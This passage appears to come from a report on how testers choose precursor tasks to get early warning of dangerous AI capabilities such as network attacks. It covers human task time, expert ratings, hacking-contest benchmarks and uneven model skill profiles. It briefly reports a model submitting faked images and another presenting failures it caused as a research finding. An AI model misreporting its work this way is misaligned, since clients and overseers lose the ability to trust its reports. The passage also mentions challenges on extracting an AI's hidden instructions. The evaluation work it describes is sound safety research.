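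Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on one difficulty group at a time and tested them on the others. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and training at one end of the scale sometimes made a model worse at the other. A developer who trains heavily on hard problems could therefore raise a model's success on those problems without a matching gain on easy ones. That would at least change how far apart the model acquires easier and harder skills, and with enough training it might change the order.

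Two of the strongest models that Wu and colleagues tested differ in this way, so no single order of difficulty fits both. GPT-5.5's best category was plans that lack something essential, like the car wash trip without the car, where it avoided the trap 52.8% of the time. That was Claude Opus 4.7's worst category, at 30.3%. On plans that break a rule, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 63.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 46.4%. The questions are unusual, and a different prompt might shrink the difference. Still, the models differ even though both come from leading developers whose training data presumably overlaps a great deal.

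The objection therefore limits how far testers can trust a fitted ladder, but doesn't make it useless. The ladder's order is most likely to hold for a new model from a familiar family, and for tasks that are far apart on it. The order is least certain for a model whose developer has changed the training mix. When Minniti and colleagues made harder tasks more common in training, their networks learned most of those tasks first. A stricter test would leave out every model from one developer, fit the ladder to the rest, and count the pairs of tasks whose order of difficulty is reversed for the excluded models.

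## Human task time and expert ratings as predictors of AI success

For a task that no model has solved, testers usually judge difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person or how hard experts say it is. Researchers have studied human completion time more closely, largely because METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses it to track progress in AI.

### How METR times people

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one task, a person needs about 3 seconds to identify which of four files is a shell script. In another, a person needs about an hour to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

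METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as quickly as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, except for 21 tasks whose length researchers had to estimate. Failed attempts are left out, although nearly half of the human attempts at the longer tasks failed (272 of 558). A task that everyone finishes in an hour therefore has the same length as one that only a few people finish, also in an hour.

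Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted this curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

In this formula, *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes people, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the Rasch model with the logarithm of human time in place of fitted difficulty, except that each model can have its own slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 on METR's tasks, so each doubling of human time cuts the odds of success by nearly half.

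For a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives:

| Length for people | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of success** | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

With one attempt at each task, this model has about a 5% chance (0.23 × 0.23) of failing a given 15-minute task and solving a given four-hour one. It is 11 times as likely to solve the 15-minute task and fail the four-hour one. For a 30-minute task and a one-hour task, it has an 18% chance of solving only the longer one and a 32% chance of solving only the shorter one. A twofold difference in human time is therefore weak evidence about which of two tasks a model will solve first.

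Across all the tasks, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates, averaged across models. But the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and 66 of the 170 are single steps that take half a minute or less. Human time can distinguish these from eight-hour research projects and still be a poor predictor of which of two similarly long tasks models are more likely to complete.

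### Reversals that repeated tests don't remove

Repeating each task would remove most reversals if every attempt were independent, but a model's results on the same task are much more consistent than independent attempts would be. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a tester picks two of these tasks at random, there is a 22% chance that GPT-5 always solves one and always fails the other, and the human times are too similar to predict which one it solves.

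Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern when they reanalysed METR's data, which by then covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task several times, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases. If success depended only on the system and the task's human time, the figure would be about 60%.

Many reversals will therefore persist when the tests are repeated, because some four-hour tasks suit a model better than some 15-minute tasks do. If a tester has chosen such a pair as target and precursor, the result is a real inversion.

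### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR assumes in its formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead used the data to estimate the curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. They required only that longer tasks never count as easier and that all 26 systems share one curve. In a fuller version, they also let each task be harder or easier than its length predicts, with part of that difference shared among similar tasks.

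The curve is close to a straight line for most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. To test the curve, they repeatedly left out about a fifth of the 79 task families and predicted the results for those families from the others. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the straight and flexible versions nearly coincide.

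The straight line has a slope of 0.6, which means the odds of a model solving a 3-minute task are about seven times its odds of solving a 30-minute one. On the flexible curve, the two tasks are almost equally hard on average. A precursor that takes people 3 minutes would therefore give little warning of a target that takes them 30, because a model that becomes able to do one will usually be able to do the other. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it raises the difficulty for models much more.

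The flat stretch may be specific to METR's tasks, which change in kind as well as length. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success drops suddenly where the single-step questions end and the longer tasks begin. Human time probably predicts success partly because longer tasks also differ in kind.

Nobody knows the shape of the curve relating AI success to human task time for much longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume it stays straight beyond the current range, and METR warns that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. AISI's simulated network attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours, which puts it in the range where human time is least well tested as a predictor.

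### Whose time to use

The people METR timed were skilled but new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a code base's regular maintainers to make a small set of real repairs. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would.

A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, and only 4 doublings separate a 15-minute task from a four-hour one. Testers could therefore rank two tasks in the wrong order if they time different kinds of people on them. Suppose an outsider takes two hours to break into a practice server, and a company's own administrator estimates that taking over its network would take one hour. Taking over the network then looks easier than its precursor, breaking into the server, but only because the administrator already knows the network.

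Models also did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features that tend to make real work harder than a test, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. A real attack is likely to have more of these features than a practice puzzle, which should widen the gap in difficulty between them. A wider gap is reassuring for a tester who uses the puzzle as a precursor, but the messiness also makes the size of the gap harder to predict.

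### When longer work isn't harder

METR's cross-domain study applied the same method to nine benchmarks. The link between task length and difficulty was even stronger in competitive programming than in METR's own tasks, but weak in tests of video understanding. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. In another test, METR counted only the parts of the video that a viewer needs to answer the question, and still found no clear relationship between length and success.

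METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps, because the question stays about the same size and a person can skip through the video to find the answer. Price was no better a guide on a set of freelance programming jobs, where the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with what the client had offered to pay. So a convenient substitute for human effort can fail to predict AI success even in software, where human time predicts it well.

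The study also shows why testers shouldn't compare times across different kinds of work. In early 2025, the best models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for programming and reasoning. A model with a 100-minute horizon in programming might have had a horizon of only 2 minutes on screen, so it would have been more likely to write a program that takes a person an hour than to complete a ten-minute errand in a web browser. One screen benchmark's creators attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, a problem that hardly affects how long a person takes.

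Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a much weaker relationship in ordinary office and professional work. They took more than 6,000 job tasks from a US Department of Labor list, keeping those where a language model could plausibly save time. They gave examples of these tasks to 41 models, and people with experience of the work rated the answers. An answer succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

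In the job study, a tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points for a typical task. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data in the same way, the log-odds fell by 1.08. The difference is larger for individual models, because pooling weak and strong models flattens the curve. METR's usual slope for a single model is 0.6 per doubling, or about 2 per tenfold increase, while fitting the job study's models one at a time didn't make their curves much steeper.

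Their fitted curve gives a success rate of 67% on 15-minute tasks and 59% on four-hour tasks. A model that attempted one task of each length once would pass only the short one about 27% of the time and only the long one about 20% of the time. When a model passes just one of the two, human time is therefore only slightly better than chance at predicting which.

The slope also varied by type of job, and in half of the 22 job families it was not distinguishable from zero. Some of these families had too few ratings for a precise estimate, but healthcare practitioners had more than 5,000, and their slope was only −0.06. Even in computer and mathematical jobs, the slope was only −0.29, so METR's steep curve isn't a general feature of computing work.

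Raters reported how long each task would take, and poor estimates would flatten the curve. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the difference. They think the kind of work matters more. METR's tasks have fairly definite right answers that a program can check, while the job tasks have many acceptable ones. The job tasks also came with all the necessary information in the prompt, and models had to answer in at most 700 words. A person may need four hours to read for and draft a policy memo, but a model writes it in one go, without the long series of actions in which one mistake can ruin a software project or a network attack.

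A flat curve is bad for early warning because models improve on short and long tasks together. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the best models' success on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% to over 70%, yet they reached 80% only on tasks of five minutes or less. A tester who required 80% success on a 15-minute precursor and 50% on a 1.5-hour target would have seen models pass the target while still failing the precursor.

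### Short computer tasks that agents fail

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) compares human time with agents' success. It tests agents on 108 realistic jobs on a simulated desktop, such as filing an expenses claim with evidence from emails, bank records and an earlier report. The typical job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs.

The researchers grouped the tasks by human time and by the average partial score of five models. A task was easy for people if it took under 30 minutes and hard if it took over two hours. It was easy for agents if their average score was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3.

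Of the tasks that were easy for people, 44.4% were hard for agents and only 11.1% were easy. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents. Agents therefore tend to have more difficulty with tasks that take people longer, but there are many exceptions. If we draw one task at random from each human group, there is about an 11% chance that only the quick task is hard for agents, compared with a 42% chance of the expected result, that only the long task is. These figures are rough because the quick group may contain as few as nine tasks, since its percentages are all exact ninths.

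One of the exceptions is a booking website with an advertisement that keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it without thinking. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the close button and decides to click it, but by then the button has moved. Agents also often fail to check an edited image or video by eye, which people do easily. Neither obstacle adds much to the time a person needs.

These failures depend partly on the agents' inputs and tools. An agent that received continuous video might close the advertisement easily, and one that could remove it through the browser's code wouldn't need to click. If a tester's precursor task involves a moving screen and the target task can be done from a command line, ranking them by human time could easily put them in the wrong order.

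Job length still affects success in these tasks, especially whether a model finishes the whole job. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the jobs that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models compared completed any that take longer. Longer jobs give the agent more chances to lose track of something, though short jobs can also be hard for many reasons.

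### Times from hacking contests

AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each narrow hacking task it gives to models. It has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes such times as "inexact predictors of performance", because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

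Earlier researchers often used *first-solve time*, the time the fastest team took in the original contest. First-solve times for the capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench ranged from under 5 minutes to more than 24 hours. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used them as the main reference point for estimating other times. Peters later agreed that they reflect the fastest team rather than a typical expert, which could help explain why the resulting horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

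In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested how well first-solve times match difficulty for models. They estimated each task's difficulty from models' results and converted it into a predicted human time. On METR's tasks, difficulty and the logarithm of human time were closely related, with an R² of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect fit). On Cybench, the R² between predicted and actual first-solve times was only 0.45, and they had to leave out every challenge that no model had solved. Claude Mythos Preview has solved all of Cybench, so the benchmark's first-solve times are now mostly of historical interest.

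Lyptus Research has since built a set of security time horizons with help from ten professional experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours when limited to two million tokens per task.

### Challenges that changed places

Solve rates are another way to compare people with models. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new capture-the-flag challenges. They gave the same challenges to 12 agent set-ups, pairing four agent programs with three Claude models. The best set-up solved 12 challenges and would have come second among the human teams.

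Averaging the solve rates within each category gives:

| Category | Human teams | Agent set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 47% | 50% |
| Forensics | 33% | 44% |
| Reverse engineering | 20% | 17% |
| Other (such as coding and hardware) | 17% | 28% |
| Web | 7% | 21% |

Reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its original code, was the third easiest category for people and the hardest for agents. The other four categories were in the same order of difficulty for both. Individual challenges were also in a similar order for people and agents, with a rank correlation of about .87, or .67 without the five challenges that no agent solved. Of the 121 pairs of challenges whose solve rates differed both among people and among agents, 13 (11%) were in opposite orders for the two groups.

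The clearest reversal in difficulty between people and agents involved a cryptography challenge and a logic puzzle. Among human teams, 63% solved the cryptography challenge and 44% solved the puzzle, while 33% of agents solved the challenge and 92% solved the puzzle. Most of the other reversals could be chance, because with only 12 agent set-ups, one extra solve raises the agents' solve rate by 8 percentage points.

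Tang and colleagues found that agents did best on challenges they could solve by writing and running a program. Many cryptography challenges are like this, since the solver reads a file or two and then writes a script. Agents also did well in forensics, where much of the work is extracting evidence in repetitive steps. They had more trouble with challenges that required several complicated tools or continued interaction with a live system.

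Some of these problems came from the set-up, not the model. In one reverse engineering challenge, the solver had to find the password for a program that opened in a window. The agent's computer had no display, so the program wouldn't start, and the agent used up its budget trying to fix that. It solved the challenge after a person told it to read the code instead and gave it a file that the firewall had blocked. Two of the agent programs failed both web challenges, largely because their tools couldn't hold a continuous session with a website. The best agent didn't have this limit, and it solved both with the strongest model.

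The human solve rates also partly reflect AI work, because the organisers gave participants an AI assistant that could use the same Claude models, and many teams handed it whole challenges. This probably makes the human and agent difficulty rankings look more alike than they would otherwise.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger set of challenges, all about attacking AI systems. It tested 12 models on 70 of them, usually giving each model ten attempts per challenge. It also reports the success rates of people who had tried some of these challenges on a public website.

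| Challenge | People who solved it | Models that solved it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| bear4 | 82% | 9 |
| puppeteer4 | 60% | 2 |
| canadianeh | 38% | 7 |
| popcorn | 38% | 0 |
| miner | 13% | 1 |
| turtle | 6% | 3 |

Only 4 of 69 people solved "turtle", but three models solved it. Each of those models succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so this is weak evidence that "turtle" is easier for models than "popcorn". One of them, a small Llama model that failed almost everything else, took only about 20 seconds, so a lucky guess or a shortcut is quite likely.

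The comparison between "miner" and "puppeteer4" is more convincing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved "miner" in half of its attempts but failed "puppeteer4" all ten times, although far more people had solved "puppeteer4". If its true success rate on "puppeteer4" were also 50%, the chance of ten straight failures would be about one in a thousand. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini solved "puppeteer4" at least once but never "miner", so no human ranking of the two tasks could be right for all three models.

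Human solve rates on a public website are an imperfect measure of difficulty because people choose which challenges to try, and one that looks hard may attract mainly experts. The recorded times are even less reliable. The average for "bear4" is 41.6 hours even though most people solved it, presumably because the times include nights and days away from the computer.

### How well experts' ratings do

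Experts' ratings predicted the average results well in Dawson and colleagues' study. Across all 12 models, the success rate was 31.7% on challenges rated easy, 10.7% on medium ones and 1.8% on hard ones. Only the small Llama model did better on a harder tier than on the one below, through its single success on "turtle". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, had success rates of 65.1%, 31.7% and 14%. Its odds of success were therefore about 11 times as high on an easy challenge as on a hard one, the same ratio that METR's formula gives for a 16-fold difference in human time.

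The ratings predicted AI success less well for particular kinds of challenge. Two challenges that involved getting an AI system to reveal its hidden instructions were rated easy, but only one model solved each, in one attempt out of ten. People's success rates were 28% and 31%, so the experts seem to have misjudged the difficulty for people as well as models.

In the university contest, the organisers' ratings predicted that agents would do better on easy challenges than on the rest, but didn't distinguish medium from hard. The 12 agent set-ups solved about 43% of the easy challenges, 22% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. The figure for hard challenges excludes one recorded solve that is inconsistent with the agent's point total. There were only two hard challenges, so this is a weak test of the ratings.

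A rating of "hard" also doesn't show how long a challenge will stay out of reach. Irregular, a security company, tests models on challenges that experts have sorted into tiers. In the hard tier, which requires finding and exploiting flaws at an expert level, models scored near zero until the middle of 2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. The scores come from different models and set-ups, so better tools may account for some of the jump, but developers would have had equally little warning whatever the cause.

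### Choosing a precursor by human time

Human time is most useful for ordering two tasks when they are the same kind of work, were timed with similar people, and the target task takes many times longer because it has more steps that depend on each other. One example is hacking a single machine compared with hacking ten connected machines. Human time is less useful for comparing a multiple-choice test about hacking with an actual attack, even if the test takes minutes and the attack takes days, because they are different kinds of work. It is also less useful when a short practical task needs vision or quick reactions and the target task needs neither. In such cases, testers would need results from models to justify the order.

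Where the comparison is fair, the growth rate of time horizons gives a rough estimate of the warning gap. A 16-fold difference in human time is four doublings. In the Lyptus Research figures, the hacking horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the average gap would be about 23 months. On METR's original trend, with a doubling every 207 days, it would be about 27 months.

Those are averages, and the gap between a particular precursor and its target could be much shorter. When a model's horizon reaches 15 minutes, METR's formula already gives it an 8% chance of completing a four-hour task. Models tend to solve a given task nearly always or hardly ever, so the model may already be able to solve about one in twelve four-hour tasks. If the target is one of them, success on the precursor would not provide any advance warning.

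Testers can reduce the risk of relying on an unusually difficult precursor by using several. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 23% chance of failing any one 15-minute task. If a tester uses nine such tasks and their difficulties are unrelated, the model has about a 4% chance of failing most of them. The tasks should come from different families, since Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in the same family tend to be unexpectedly hard or easy together. But adding precursors can't show whether the target is one of the long tasks that are unexpectedly easy for models.

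## Models that solve hard problems and fail easier ones

Some famously hard tasks have turned out to be unexpectedly easy for models. In 2026 AI systems settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, yet the best public models still failed more than half of a set of ordinary freelance jobs. A model has a *jagged profile* when its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human order from easy to hard. This seems to be a problem for anyone who relies on precursor tasks, but how serious it is depends on which order of difficulty the profile departs from.

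### Uneven compared with people or with other models

Suppose people find it easier to close a pop-up advertisement than to write a working exploit, but every model so far has learned to write exploits first. All these models are jagged by human standards, and an expert who chose closing pop-ups as the precursor would have had no warning before models could write exploits. But because the models all learned the two skills in the same order, a tester could see this order in their results and choose a better precursor.

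If half the models instead learned to close the advertisement first, a difficulty ladder built from past models' results would be as useless for this pair as the expert's opinion. Such a ladder is unreliable only when models differ from each other in the order they learn tasks, whereas most of the famous examples of jaggedness compare models with people.

### Open problems and freelance jobs

In July 2026 Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes the counterexample, a map from three-dimensional space to itself that meets the conjecture's condition but has no inverse. Checking the counterexample took less than a day, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

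In the same month Fable 5 scored 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built this test from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including animation, architecture and audio production. Reviewers compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the next model at 8.3%, though Fable 5 had three times the budget per project.

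*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before its release, Fable 5.2 also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out so that a computer could check every step.

Most people would find the freelance jobs easier than the mathematics, but the jobs aren't components of it. Refuting a conjecture doesn't require being able to animate a logo, so a model that can do the first and not the second isn't missing a prerequisite.

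It isn't clear that the mathematics is easier for the models than the projects in the Remote Labor Index. A model can refute a conjecture with one valid counterexample, however many attempts failed before it, while the Remote Labor Index measures the share of projects completed well. News of a solved problem doesn't include how many other problems the same model failed to solve. If someone gave Fable 5 a list of 240 famous open problems, it would almost certainly solve fewer than 16.1% of them. Comparing a single success with an average is the same mistake as using a looser pass mark for the target capability than for the precursor.

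Some of the contrast probably comes from how easily developers can check the work. In December 2026 an internal Claude research model settled the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a rule that moves the points of a space without stretching any of them too far) on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed part of the space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the computer version of the proof, which passed three separate proof checkers. (Fable 5.2 is a different model, so its freelance score can't be paired with this result as if one model had produced both.)

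Freelance work has no such checker. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges on the projects, the judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, and a reviewer could detect this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shapes. Since reinforcement learning works best on results that are easy to check, we should expect models to be stronger at proofs than at animation. Network attacks are also easier to check than animation, so a model's weakness at freelance work is no reason to expect it to be weak at hacking.

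### Two kinds of work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and how their performance still varies by task. OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

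Most engineers would probably find it easier to monitor a training run for problems than to write code that serves a model quickly across many chips. Neither task is part of the other, so the figures would not be evidence of a missing prerequisite even if people found the two equally hard.

They do show how much the kind of work matters. In October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, so doubling the human time cut the odds of success by a factor of about 1.6. Going from monitoring to serving code cut the odds by a factor of 11, equivalent to just over five doublings of human time. The comparison is rough because researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may have affected the trend.

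In each month, the agents completed a larger share of the shorter tasks than of the longer ones, as is usual. In March the shares were 23% and 13%, and both had risen by October.

### Simple mistakes, old and new

In 2024, people liked to show that a chatbot that could write essays miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Many such weaknesses have since disappeared, but in 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pointed out that the best systems scored a little over 40% on simple computer errands that took people about two minutes, although models could do software tasks that took people an hour.

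OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on the much longer desktop jobs in OSWorld 2.0, compared with a best result of 20.6% in the benchmark's original paper. The earlier figure counted only completed jobs, and OpenAI's may give credit for partly finished ones, so the real improvement could be smaller than the gap between the scores. The ARC tests were for years the standard example of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. The model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

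The remaining failures tend to be in judgement. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Fable 5.2's unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The model worked out how to control a small keyboard that has no public instructions and wrote six games for it on the first try. But when Mollick asked for a fun website recreating a notoriously hard literature course taught by W. H. Auden, the first version was accurate but very dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick mentioned it, but it didn't identify any of them itself.

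This is one professor's experience, and Mollick admits that it is sometimes hard to tell a weakness in the model from an unclear request. But a student who was asked to make a fun website would probably notice that the result was boring.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a more consequential mistake, in the sort of work their organisation does every day. They asked GPT-6 Astra, which scores 98% on the hardest tier of a research-level maths benchmark, to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It gave those models too few tokens to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

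Here the simple skill is part of the harder one. To run a sound experiment of this kind, a researcher must give the models enough tokens to answer, or at least notice when they couldn't. GPT-6 Astra did neither, so its experiment was unsound, as the ordering assumption predicts. Its impressive success at maths doesn't contradict the assumption, because maths doesn't require setting a token budget.

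In a November retest that included the newest models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). That result doesn't mean GPT-6.2 Astra would make its predecessor's mistake about tokens.

The way people collect failures also makes models look more jagged than they are. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. The model still failed to design a clean graphic from examples of Epoch's style, so it could do the easier task before the harder one, as expected. Removing tasks that models can do makes sense for measuring what is left to automate, but anyone who looks only at the remaining tasks will see the failures without the easier successes that came before them.

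### Leading models with different strengths

Unevenness between models is a separate matter. The launch comparison for Fable 5.2 is a small example, with figures from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 61.2% |
| Business automation | 51.4% | 53.9% |
| Code good enough to merge (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | 41.1% |

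Fable is better than Carbon, a Google model, at both kinds of coding, while Carbon is better at business automation. Yet both models do best on FrontierSWE and worst on FrontierCode. The order of difficulty is the same for both, so a ladder built from Fable's results would have worked for Carbon. Differences in the models' strengths change that order only when they outweigh the difference in difficulty between two tasks.

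Even the models' change in rank between tests may be partly due to how the tests were set up. On FrontierCode, Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon. On a test of knowledge work, the ranking depends on the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly beats Fable when judges compare their answers head to head, but Fable meets the written requirements more often.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a more marked weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on its 206 tasks from 11 professional fields, but the paper calls the model bad at software engineering. The fields average only 19 tasks each, so four more successes would raise a field's score by about 21 percentage points. The finding needs a larger test before it is used to support a theory.

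On the trick questions about plans that can't work, GPT-5.5 did best in the category where Claude Opus 4.7 did worst. Clear reversals like this seem easier to find among narrow types of question than among broad tests.

### A general ability factor

Models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others, so one score helps predict another. Researchers use *factor analysis* to look for a small number of underlying abilities that could account for this.

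In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to results from 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three broad abilities rather than a single one, and these abilities (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained a large share of the differences between models. In 2025 an Epoch AI analysis found one dominant component, which looked like general capability. The next component separated the other models from Claude models, which were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and maths. The maths weakness is hard to see in the models that now solve open problems, which suggests that differences between developers' models can disappear quickly.

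Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It works much like item response theory, with benchmarks in place of test items, and estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026, while Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon tied at 166. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also have nearly the same score on the freelance projects. We would expect this if general capability mattered there too, but a single match could be chance.

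The evidence for general capability is how well the index predicts results that weren't used to calculate it. The index alone isn't evidence because, like the Rasch model, it would produce one number per model from any set of scores.

Scores can also move together because newer models are better at nearly everything. Two AI skills could improve together even if neither is a precursor to the other, because developers keep adding computing power and training data that help with both. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age.

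An AI system can be good at one thing without being generally capable. Epoch AI gives the example of chess programs from the early 1990s, which would have had time horizons of hours or days if measured by chess alone, but could do nothing else. Today's models have correlated skills partly because developers train them on almost everything, and heavy training in one field could weaken the correlation.

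### How a correlation of .90 leaves room for inversions

A correlation between two benchmarks measures whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. The ordering assumption is that a given model can do the easier of two tasks before the harder one. This assumption can be false even when the correlation is very high.

Suppose a model's level on any task is its general ability plus a strength or weakness specific to that task. Suppose also that, across all models, past and present, general ability has a standard deviation of 3 and the specific part has one of 1. If the specific parts are unrelated, models' levels on any two tasks have a correlation of 9/(9 + 1), or .90.

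Suppose the precursor is 1 unit easier than the target for the average model. For a particular model, the gap is 1 plus the difference between its specific strengths on the two tasks, and that difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If these strengths follow a bell curve, the gap is negative for 24% of models, so those models will reach the target before the precursor as they improve. These differences between models are lasting, so repeating the tests won't remove them.

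If the precursor task is 3 units easier, only 1.7% of models learn the harder task first, but the warning also comes much earlier.

The high correlation also depends on including weak models. Among the leading models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the correlation between the same two tasks would then be 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or .20. A developer who compares only this year's best models and a researcher who includes every model since 2020 can therefore both be right, even though the developer will see far more unevenness.

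A table of passes and failures would hide most of these reversals, because a model that learned the harder capability first shows the reversal only until it also passes the test for the easier sub-skill. This may partly explain why researchers find so few easy test items that most strong models fail.

### What jaggedness means for true prerequisites

Even a model with a jagged capability profile can't acquire a harder skill before an easier one that the harder skill requires. None of the contrasts from late 2026 shows a model completing a task while unable to do a step that the task requires. They do show that a skill that seems basic to people may play no part in the harder task. Testers who choose a precursor because it seems basic are assuming that models acquire skills in the same order as people, and jaggedness undermines that part of the ordering assumption.

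Jaggedness can also shorten the warning that testers get from true prerequisites. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, and a model does three of them 99% of the time and the fourth 20% of the time, so it completes the attack about 19% of the time. If the next version does the fourth step 95% of the time, the success rate rises to about 92%. A tester who had chosen any of the three strong steps as the precursor would have seen the model master it long before, and would have no sign that the attack was now close.

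The useful precursor for such a model is the step it does worst, which may differ between developers' models. Models may also improve at that step quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. If models improved that quickly at the missing step in an attack, testing twice a year might give no warning.

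## Shortcuts, recall and tools in hacking challenges

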